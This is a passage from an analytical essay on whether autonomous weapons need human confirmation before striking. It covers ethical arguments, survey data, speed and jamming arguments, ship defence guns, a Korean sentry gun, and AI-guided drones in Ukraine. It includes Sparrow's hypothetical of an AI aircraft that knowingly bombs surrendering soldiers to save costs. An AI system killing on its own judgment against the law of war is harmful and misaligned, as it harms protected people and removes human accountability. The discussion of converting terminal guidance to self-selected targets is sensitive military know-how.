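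Confirmation helps these men only if the operator can see them shortly before the weapon strikes. If the first man drops his rifle after the operator has approved the strike and can no longer stop it, he dies just as he would if a shell were already in the air. We don't blame the gunner in that case, because he can't call the shell back. It is harder to excuse an army whose weapon has a camera and can break off an attack, but strikes regardless of what the camera shows.

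### Respect for the enemy

Many people would object to a machine killing even a soldier who was still fighting. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. Sparrow looks for a basis for this intuition in an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we do to someone on purpose, even in war, we must direct at him as a person. The argument can be set out as follows:

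1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respecting him only if the killer relates to him as one person to another and acknowledges what makes him a legitimate target.
2. Only a person can relate to him in this way.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a man and attacks him, no person decides that he should die.
4. Killing him with an autonomous weapon is therefore disrespectful.

Sparrow himself gives the strongest reply to the third premise. We can think of the machine as a tool that the officer who launches it uses to kill people. She does not know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows that either, and someone who lays a mine cannot know. If respect is possible in those cases, it is possible with an autonomous weapon; otherwise the argument also condemns mines, long-range missiles and most artillery fire. Some people would accept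 that for mines, but few armies would accept it for artillery.

Skerker and colleagues summarise a related argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro. He says that legislators write morally complex laws for people to interpret, and that due process includes a chance to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. The rule about escape, for example, may be a poor fit for the wounded man crawling away. But soldiers get no hearing or appeal before the enemy shoots or shells them, so Asaro's argument is stronger for police work, where people have a right to a hearing, than for battle.

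Sparrow then offers a second version that does not depend on who does the killing:

1. What counts as disrespect depends partly on what people widely take to be disrespectful.
2. People widely see sending a machine to kill someone as deeply disrespectful.
3. An officer who does so therefore disrespects the people it kills, even if the machine is only her tool.

His evidence for the first premise is that mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man doesn't suffer. This version of the argument can apply to autonomous weapons but not to artillery, as long as people feel differently about the two. Skerker and colleagues reply that weapons widely regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, are cruel to their victims, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire the same bullet as a soldier. The corpse example partly answers this objection by showing that an act can be disrespectful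 without being cruel. The second premise, a claim about public opinion, is weaker. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

Human confirmation would satisfy the first version if the operator actually considered the man on the screen. Whether it would satisfy the second depends on what people think of a machine proposing targets for a person to approve.

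### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

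The autonomous defence system got the lowest rating of the six in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. The survey also asked people how far they agreed with a general principle, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for four of the countries:

| Item | Germany | France | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 | 5.08 |
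| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 3.89 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 | 6.13 |

People in these countries agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone, yet on average they were lukewarm or mildly favourable towards a machine that does. The wording may explain part of this, because the item describes a defensive system and "enemy units", which a respondent could picture as tanks. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have brought out the moral objection more clearly. Across the four countries, 23% to 33% of respondents also gave no rating for the autonomous system, compared with 6% to 10% who gave no answer on the principle.

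When Jungherr and colleagues modelled support for the autonomous system, the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition to lethal autonomy. Across all six uses together, that opposition made almost no difference. Each person answered the survey only once, so it cannot show what caused these attitudes. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more reason to think about such weapons.

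For most moral arguments, figures like these prove little, because most people could approve of a practice that wrongs its victims, and they are especially likely to misjudge what they owe an enemy. Sparrow's second argument is an exception because one of its premises is about what people think. Strong agreement with the principle supports that premise, but the middling ratings for the defence system do not look like shared revulsion. Another limit is that respondents judged whether each use was appropriate, which is not quite the same as judging whether it disrespects the person killed.

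The figures give a little evidence about confirmation. In the four countries, people rated software that suggests attacks 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than the system that attacks on its own. Keeping a person in the decision seems to remove some of the unease, though the gap isn't large. If opinion shifts as people get used to these weapons, the strength of an argument based on convention will change too.

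### A right that soldiers give up only to each other

Skerker and colleagues think that the respect argument points to a real wrong but misidentifies its source. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, whichever side is in the right. They explain it as a kind of contract:

1. People who join an army give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and they gain permission to attack those soldiers in return.
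2. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
3. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no life of its own to lose and no projects that matter to it.
4. Someone who holds a permission cannot pass it on to something that could never have received it.
5. An officer who leaves the choice of targets to a machine therefore wrongs the soldiers it kills.

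They compare the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. They hold that all of a machine's targets are illegitimate, however well it follows the rules, so the surrendering soldier would have had a complaint against the machine even before he raised his hands.

The argument does not apply to artillery and long-range missiles, because a person chooses the targets. A missile officer on a submarine is far from his victims, but he can still grasp the gravity of what he is doing. The argument does not apply to mines either, because Skerker and colleagues concede that a machine too simple to count as an agent is only the means by which a person kills. Their objection therefore applies to a future machine that checks carefully for signs of surrender, but not to a crude one that fires at any warm body. The crude weapon is wrong for other reasons,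 but it is odd that giving a weapon better judgment would make it wrong in a new way.

One reply is that the accountant is allowed to run her client's papers through tax software without asking whether the software can keep a secret, and an autonomous weapon may be more like the software than like the other firm. Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine could follow the rules of war well without being a moral agent, by making fewer factual errors and fewer mistakes in carrying out an attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that an officer who launches such a machine has transferred her permission to it.

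The contract is also open to doubt. Skerker and colleagues base it on voluntary enlistment and leave aside the more complex argument they would need for conscripts. Other philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause gain any permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues do not try to convince those critics, since they mainly want to explain why people who accept the doctrine find killing by machine repugnant. Even if their explanation is correct, it does not show that this reaction is justified.

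Human confirmation would satisfy this argument, perhaps too easily. Skerker and colleagues hold that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the person exercises it. A bored operator who approves a strike after half a second has that capacity, so his approval would seem to be enough, even though it gives the person targeted very little protection.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

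Nine years before his article on respect, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It knows that they have surrendered, but it may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

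1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot fairly blame the officer who launched the machine, because she did not control its choice of target.
4. We cannot blame the machine, because it cannot suffer and so we cannot punish it.
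5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but cannot fully answer for it. He thinks that requiring someone to answer for enemy deaths is a form of respect, and that without this requirement we treat our enemies like vermin. He also thinks that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

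The third premise is the one to dispute. When an officer orders artillery fire near a village, we hold her responsible for accepting the risk that some shells will stray. We can likewise blame an officer who releases an unpredictable machine where enemy soldiers are likely to surrender, because she controlled the decision to launch it. Sparrow replies that this treats a supposedly intelligent weapon as merely inaccurate, and risks punishing her for a choice the machine made. But the blame can depend on what she knew. If careful tests gave her good reason to trust the machine, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody deserves punishment, as sometimes happens with ordinary weapons.

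Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that by their nature typically leave nobody responsible. The strength of his objection therefore depends a good deal on how often a machine would do something that no reasonable officer could have foreseen. Two of the people who proposed the recognition argument have pointed out that if a machine never committed such a wrong, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could be blamed for one.

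The argument does not condemn artillery or guided missiles, and in 2007 Sparrow grouped the autonomous weapons then in service with other long-range weapons that may go astray. He thinks it does count against anti-personnel mines, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for who dies. This is less clear, since an officer who orders a minefield laid on a path to a well seems fully responsible for the villagers it kills.

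Sparrow agrees that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expects the pace of combat to remove that person from the decision. He also warns that if pilots see only icons that software has labelled as friend or foe, it is doubtful that we can blame them for relying on a wrong label. The same applies to the crawling soldier. An operator who sees the man's leg and the blood behind him can answer for approving a shot, but the approval of an operator who sees only a red square mainly gives the army someone to blame.

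### A machine that need not kill

Wood takes a different approach. For the sake of argument he grants everything that Arkin claims for machines, and concludes that machines this good should not kill:

1. Morality and the law of war forbid weapons that cause more injury than their military purpose requires.
2. Disabling an enemy soldier usually serves that purpose as well as killing him.
3. A machine that aims better than any person, and can move closer because its own loss matters little, could disable soldiers without aiming to kill them.
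4. Designing such a machine to kill would therefore cause unnecessary deaths.

The legal part of the first premise comes from Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In practice, the machine would shoot at arms, legs or the lower torso. Wood acknowledges that some of those wounds would be fatal. He argues that it is reasonable to put a machine, but not a soldier, at extra risk to spare an enemy's life.

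The obvious objection is that wounding may not work as well as killing, since a man with a shattered knee can still throw a grenade or use a radio. Wood admits he has no direct answer if killing brings a military advantage. He relies instead on Article 36 of the same protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and argues that they must first demonstrate the advantage. That shifts the burden of proof to states but doesn't settle whether killing brings an advantage.

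Some lawyers also hold that soldiers are lawful targets because they are soldiers, even when killing a particular one is unnecessary. Wood answers that violence must still serve a military purpose, and that Article 35 restricts the design of weapons as well as the conduct of troops. Explosives pose a more practical problem, because a missile can't be aimed at a man's knee to wound him rather than kill him. Wood suggests small drones with light firearms, and notes that a Hellfire missile costs about $117,000 while a bullet costs at most a few cents. Cheap drones that carry explosives make this comparison less persuasive.

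The argument mostly does not apply to artillery and long-range missiles. A shell cannot be aimed to wound, and the crew could not move in for a more careful shot without risking their lives. A mine cannot be aimed to wound either, so the question is whether another weapon would serve the same purpose with less injury. But the argument does apply to a remotely controlled robot that is as accurate as an autonomous one. In both cases the killing is unnecessary because the machine is precise and no one on its side is at risk, regardless of whether software or a person selects the target.

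Wood would nevertheless use a human decision as a safeguard. The machine could disable people by itself, but it would have to request permission before using force it predicted would be lethal. If nobody answered in time, it could still take actions it did not predict would kill. He also lets an operator give blanket permission for an encounter, for instance when enemy aircraft first appear. Blanket permission isn't human confirmation, and it gives much less protection. An operator's approval also can't make a killing necessary. If the crawling soldier can no longer fight, shooting him again gains nothing.

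## The argument that human confirmation is too slow

Wood's machine would have to ask a person before using lethal force and then wait for the answer. Many officers and officials think an army cannot afford that wait, because the enemy may use it to shoot first. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In combat, the side that decides and acts faster tends to win.
2. Human confirmation adds a delay to each attack.
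3. Some enemies will not accept that delay and will let their weapons attack without it.
4. A force that requires confirmation will therefore lose engagements and lives against those enemies.

The conclusion follows only if the delay is long enough to change the outcome. A five-second delay can decide whether a missile hits a ship, but it hardly matters to a bombing raid that takes a day to plan. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* applies the argument only to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming the deciding factor, and it leaves planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people.

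### Who makes the argument

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, made this argument bluntly at a defence conference in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He would let people watch what the software does, but he thought that anyone who tried to intervene would also lose, which implies that even a human veto would be too slow.

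Kendall had told Breaking Defense (2016) that American forces take care not to kill civilians and that enemies who worry less about this can decide faster. This combines two ways of deciding faster. Software may run the same checks as a person in less time, which is a reason to automate them. An army may also skip the checks and accept more dead civilians, but it can do that with human gunners too.

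AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reports that General John Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, asked whether a person facing a swarm of 100 drones could "make 100 individual engagement decisions". He also asked whether anyone needs to approve attacks on unmanned machines. In April 2021 he predicted "nuanced cases where humans just can't keep up", according to Inside Defense.

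In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave two more examples, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base.

In all of these examples the target is a missile or a drone, which can be destroyed without killing anyone. Someone can therefore accept automatic fire at these targets without accepting it at people. Even so, an automatic air-defence system can hit a civilian airliner, as Kendall himself notes in the book excerpt *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026).

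### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions are attacks, humans would no longer confirm them and could at most veto them. The doctrine also warns that the speed of future warfare and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

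The same text contains warnings that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", that forces must not rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that they need unambiguous ethical guidelines. The doctrine does not supply those guidelines. According to an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

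A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine, because "may require" is a forecast about what the force may need later. The passages Bloomberg quotes include no measurements to support that forecast.

### How many targets one operator can approve

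Human confirmation may be too slow because approving even one target takes too long, or because one operator has more targets than he can review in time. An army can fix the second problem by adding operators, but not the first.

Suppose a ship detects several missiles 12 km away and must stop them by the time they are 1.5 km away. At 300 metres per second, the missiles cover those 10.5 km in 35 seconds. If the software needs 5 seconds to process the attack and the operator needs 5 seconds to confirm each target, 30 seconds remain, enough to confirm six targets. At 900 metres per second, the missiles cover the distance in under 12 seconds, and the operator has time to confirm only one.

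In general, the number of targets *n* that one operator can approve is

*n* = ((*D* − *d*) / *v* − *m*) / *c*, rounded down,

where *D* is the distance at which the ship detects the missiles, *d* is the distance by which it must stop them, *v* is their speed, *m* is the machine's processing time and *c* is the time per confirmation.

| Missile speed | Time available | Approvals by one operator | Approvals by four operators |
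|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 35 s | 6 | 24 |
| 600 m/s | 17.5 s | 2 | 8 |
| 900 m/s | 11.7 s | 1 | 4 |
| 1,200 m/s | 8.8 s | 0 | 0 |

If the missiles fly faster than 1,050 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, no operator can finish one confirmation in time, so adding operators doesn't help. Detecting the missiles sooner would help more. If the ship detects the 900-metre-per-second missiles at 24 km, it has 25 seconds, which is enough for one operator to complete four confirmations.

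These figures are only illustrative, and they make confirmation look somewhat more workable than it would be. They leave out the time the ship's shells need to reach the missile and any slowing in the operator's judgment between the first target and the sixth.

Michael told senators in May 2026 that the interceptor would have to hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Detection and flight would use up much of that time, leaving room for fewer than the 17 approvals that the same arithmetic gives for 90 seconds. Michael's other reason for leaving the operator out is that he doubts a person could tell by eye what the interceptor was aiming at. If he is right, confirmation would add little even if there were plenty of time for it.

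People move much more slowly than missiles. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes two minutes and 13 seconds to cross 200 metres of open ground. With the same processing and confirmation times, one operator could approve 25 people crossing together, so a 5-second check of one person takes up very little of the available time.

Soldiers under fire usually dash from cover to cover, and each may be visible for only three seconds at a time. If a weapon's software needs one second, it can fire at a soldier during his dash. If it must also wait five seconds for an operator to confirm, he will be behind cover before the answer comes.

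The harm from this delay depends on what he does behind the wall. If he is about to throw a grenade into a trench full of the operator's comrades, the delay could kill them. If a drone overhead can watch the wall, it may only have to wait until he comes out, and the operator can use the time to decide whether to attack him. Three seconds of video is also weak evidence that he is a soldier, since civilians run between walls when there is shooting. The software has the least evidence in the cases where waiting for confirmation does the most harm.

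### Guns that defend ships

The argument is strongest for Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun. In automatic mode, it fights without its crew, and its computer identifies threats to the ship from the movement of approaching objects. Once the gun fires, its radar tracks both the target and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then signals that it recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. Confirmation delays firing by the time the operator takes to respond to the signal.

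That time matters because Phalanx, according to the U.S. Navy, is an inner layer of defence against threats that have already got past the fleet's other weapons. A later version added a camera so that the gun could also engage helicopters and small boats, and it has a man-in-the-loop system for these targets. They are slower than missiles, which leaves more time for a person to decide. A speedboat moving at 20 metres per second needs nearly nine minutes to cover the distance that the slower missile covers in 35 seconds. It also has people on board, who may be fishermen.

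Larger air-defence systems work similarly. Patriot, which fires missiles from the ground, and Aegis, which controls the air defences of warships, have long had automatic modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as Breaking Defense (2024) reports. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automatic air defences work only within narrow limits that people have set in advance. A crew can switch to automatic mode when it expects missiles and switch back when airliners are nearby. The speed argument is sound for this kind of weapon, because a delay can let a missile sink the ship and the target is usually a machine.

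### A sentry gun on the Korean border

The South Korean SGR-A1 is a better test of whether the argument extends to people. Samsung Techwin and Korea University began developing this sentry gun in 2003 to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It carries a machine gun and can detect a person about 4 km away by day and 2 km at night. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and demands an access code, using voice recognition to check the reply. If the person does not quickly give the right code, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. An operator can override it and speak to the intruder through its audio system.

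Accounts conflict on whether the robot can shoot by itself. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described two modes, one in which a soldier fires the gun and a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode" in which the robot does. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman said that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at people or objects they detected. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, though it may be true. South Korea keeps the programme secret, including the number of guns in place, so outsiders can't confirm which account is right.

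Inspecting the gun might not show whether a person must confirm each kill either. Kendall describes the human decision in a modern weapon as a switch, usually a digital one, which software elsewhere in the system could close without a person. A gun that now requires confirmation may therefore need only a change of setting to fire without it.

The case for automatic fire is much weaker here than on a ship. A man running towards the gun at night at 5 metres per second from 2 km away needs more than six minutes to reach it. The gun also has to order him to stop and ask for a code. An operator can study the picture and decide while the gun waits for the code, so confirmation need not add any delay. In general, only the part of confirmation that can't be done during other steps delays an attack.

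Speed would matter more if an infiltrator appeared among trees fifty metres away and opened fire, or if hundreds of soldiers charged at once. Running at 4 metres per second, 100 soldiers would cross 200 metres of open ground in 50 seconds. One operator could approve nine of them at 5 seconds each, so the army would need 12 operators to approve them all, which is demanding but possible. In an open assault, an operator could instead designate the whole formation as a single target. South Korea's armed forces are only about half the size of North Korea's, so any way to use fewer soldiers is attractive.

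A lone figure in the zone is harder to judge, because he may be an infiltrator or a North Korean soldier trying to defect, and neither would know the access code. An operator with two minutes to talk to him has a fair chance of finding out which. Removing the operator would save seconds the army doesn't need and risk killing a man who is trying to surrender.

### What the US Air Force timed

The best public measurements of decision speed come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of trials the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. In the first trial, software sped up a command staff's decisions sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense.

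The second trial, in the summer of 2025, tested the single step of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. People working in the usual way produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

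Accuracy mattered as well as speed, and accounts of it differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Claude concluded that for the foreseeable future a person would still have to check the plans and make the decision.

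The software did better in the third trial, where it drew up whole courses of action, such as a route and supporting aircraft for a bomber. It took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

The comparison put the human participants at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trials, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing data so that its software could process them. None of the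 tools was ready for operational use.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined several AI tools. One air battle manager said his team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). This was one participant's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

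The reported figures compare planning by people with planning by software, and none of them measures how long a person took to approve a target. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. So the trials are good evidence that human staff work is slow, but they don't show that confirmation was the bottleneck.

As software speeds up the other steps in an attack, human confirmation takes up a larger share of the total time, which strengthens the argument against it. Suppose an officer takes one minute to approve a plan. If people need 16 minutes to make the plan, approval takes 6% of the total time. If software makes the plan in eight seconds, approval takes nearly 90%. But if an aircraft then needs 20 minutes to reach the target, approval takes only about 5%.

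### Finding targets and reaching them

In many campaigns, the slow part has been finding targets. General Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that they left a great deal of intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. Admiral Brad Cooper, who later took the same post, said in March 2026 that AI now speeds up work that used to take hours or days, and that humans still authorise the strikes, according to Defence Industry Europe.

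In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the American military attacked targets rapidly while saying that people still made the final decision. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration that American forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. If an officer had spent five minutes on each target, the approvals would have taken 167 hours of work, which two officers on duty at all times could have managed. At 20 minutes per target, seven would have been enough. Armies have that many officers, but they may not have enough with the necessary rank and training, or enough lawyers to advise them.

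GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson, who says that the Pentagon's Maven system went from processing around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models. Approving 5,000 targets a day at five minutes each would keep 17 officers busy around the clock. A commander with only three would have to add officers, attack fewer targets or shorten each review to under a minute. Hurried reviews may catch few mistakes, but with enough officers, each target could still get the full five minutes.

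An officer can also review the target while the drone is on its way. If the flight to a trench takes ten minutes, confirmation adds no delay as long as he decides before the drone arrives. This requires a radio link, which jamming often cuts.

### Whether the faster side wins

Speed helps most in a duel, where each side can destroy the other. If two gun crews take turns to fire, each with a chance *p* of destroying the other per shot, the crew that fires first wins with probability 1/(2 − *p*). That crew has an 83% chance of winning if each shot has an 80% chance of success, but only a 53% chance if each shot has a 10% chance of success.

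Accuracy can make up for firing second. If the faster crew succeeds with 40% of its shots, perhaps because it wastes some on decoys, and the slower one with 80%, the slower crew wins about 55% of the time. This supports human confirmation only if confirming makes the shots more accurate. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by the US National Defense University, similarly argues that human involvement may cause some delay, but that the delay can allow more accurate discernment. That benefit can't be assumed, because in the third Air Force trial the faster planner was also the better one.

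Enemies can also exploit an autonomous weapon's fast reactions. A gun that fires within a second at anything resembling a drone will also fire at a cheap imitation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warns that enemies will use false data and electronic warfare to mislead autonomous weapons.

Many attacks are against targets that neither shoot back nor move, such as fuel depots. In such attacks, the attacker may lose nothing by spending five minutes checking who is inside.

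### What the enemy will do

The argument depends heavily on the claim that enemies will do without human confirmation, and its proponents usually offer little evidence for that claim. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. His example was a sensor that detects movement and a weapon that then fires automatically, but he named no particular weapon. Kendall writes that some states and groups "will not hesitate" to adopt lethal autonomy, whatever the ethical concerns.

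They may well be right. An army that is losing, or that cares little about civilians, has strong reasons to give up human confirmation. But even a ruthless commander has selfish reasons to keep it, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill his own troops or waste ammunition he can't replace. Knowing whether the enemy has given up confirmation would require seeing how it uses its weapons in battle, because an inspector who examined them in a warehouse could easily miss a software setting that bypasses the operator.

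This uncertainty encourages both sides to assume the worst. Kendall has heard representatives of several liberal democracies say they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled states will. The other side can read those statements and conclude that it should pursue the technology too.

What an enemy permits its own weapons to do doesn't affect the defence of a ship, because a missile approaching at 900 metres per second leaves the same 12 seconds whether a person or a computer launched it. It matters more when the two sides' machines hunt each other, as in a dogfight between an aircraft that waits for approval and one that doesn't, than when a machine hunts a man on foot.

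### Fast exchanges that nobody intended

Weapons that react in seconds can start a fight that neither government wants. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, and each lets its ships fire back automatically. One ship's software mistakes a survey drone for a missile and shoots at it. The other ship's software registers an attack and launches missiles at the first ship, which returns fire. The exchange might take less than a minute, and no officer has decided to attack. If both navies required an officer's confirmation before firing at a ship, the software's mistake would start a fight only if an officer made a mistake too.

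Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI is shortening the time between identifying and striking targets. He added that opaque systems increase the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to the UN News report reproduced in kolaking's *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*. No known war has started this way, so nobody can estimate the risk with much confidence. It is probably greatest in a crisis, when forces are close together and each expects the other to attack.

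The danger comes mainly from automatic retaliation. Phalanx fires at objects close to the ship, and its shells cannot reach a fleet over the horizon. A mistake may kill the crew of a passing aircraft, which could cause a crisis, but the gun cannot continue the fight by itself. A ship that has shot down the incoming missiles can often take a minute to decide whether to sink the vessel that launched them, though the enemy may use that minute to fire again.

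Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, expects large swarms of cooperating drones within the next several decades. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing her interview with him, reports that he thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic but "circuit breakers" are vital. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. A military version might make weapons stop after a first exchange of fire until officers on both sides had worked out what happened. This would be hard to arrange because a commander who suspects the enemy's weapons are still active has a strong reason to keep his own on.

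## Attacking without a radio link: drones in Libya and Ukraine

The other main military reason for dropping human confirmation is jamming. An operator who confirms targets remotely needs a radio link to receive the drone's video and send back a decision. A jammer blocks that link with radio noise, so the decision never reaches the drone, and deciding faster or adding operators doesn't help.

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times). A radio link can also reveal the operator's location. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times) that drone pilots have become prime targets. Armies therefore have some reason to fly drones without a radio link even where there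 is no jamming.

This argument doesn't depend on how long a person takes to decide, so it can apply even to slow targets. But it justifies skipping confirmation only when the operator could not have approved the target before jamming cut off his view of it.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is the usual way to let a person choose the target and still reach it despite jamming. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew a small drone with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving. Once the software had locked onto the car, he let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres.

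After the lock, the software looks for the same object in each new video frame and steers the drone towards it. The software runs on a small computer inside the drone, so the drone no longer needs the pilot or the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance and target locking among the narrow, predictable tasks for which machine learning is easier to build into drones.

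The same airframe, camera and computer could support an autonomous weapon. The Fourth Law's software already recognises vehicles and tanks. To remove the pilot's choice, a programmer could add a rule that makes the drone lock onto the object that best matches the target profile, if the match is close enough. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of technology can be used to navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. His test chief said that humans select the target for the company's drones.

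Selecting a target is much harder for software than following one a pilot has marked, though the change in code may be small. When a pilot marks a truck, he has already excluded the burnt-out wreck beside it, the ambulance behind it and his own side's truck on the next road. The software only has to keep track of the truck he marked. If it selects the truck itself, it has to make all those judgments correctly too, often from a smaller and blurrier image.

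A drone can be almost entirely automated and still need a person to order the attack. Ukraine has tested an interceptor against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at its cities. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the system automates 95% of the interception. The operator still selects the target and gives the command to attack, and the drone does the rest.

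### Hit rates and the tenfold claim

The Fourth Law says its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, Hindustan Times reports. If so, the drone cost per hit falls by 40% to 78%. A fivefold rise is possible only if at most one drone in five hit its target before, which is plausible under heavy jamming. But the company sells the module, and the claim comes without the numbers of flights and hits behind it.

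Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed in a September 2026 press release, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Another translation, *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, has "the number of hits" instead. In both versions, the ministry counted successes, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

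The ministry's claim is good evidence, if the count is honest, that Ukraine uses terminal guidance much more than it did. It is weak evidence of how well the guidance works, because the ministry gave neither the starting number nor the number of attempts. Suppose that Ukrainian units went from 200 AI-guided hits a month to 2,000, and that the first 200 took 500 attacks. The hit rate would have stayed at 40% if the later 2,000 hits took 5,000 attacks, but halved if they took 10,000.

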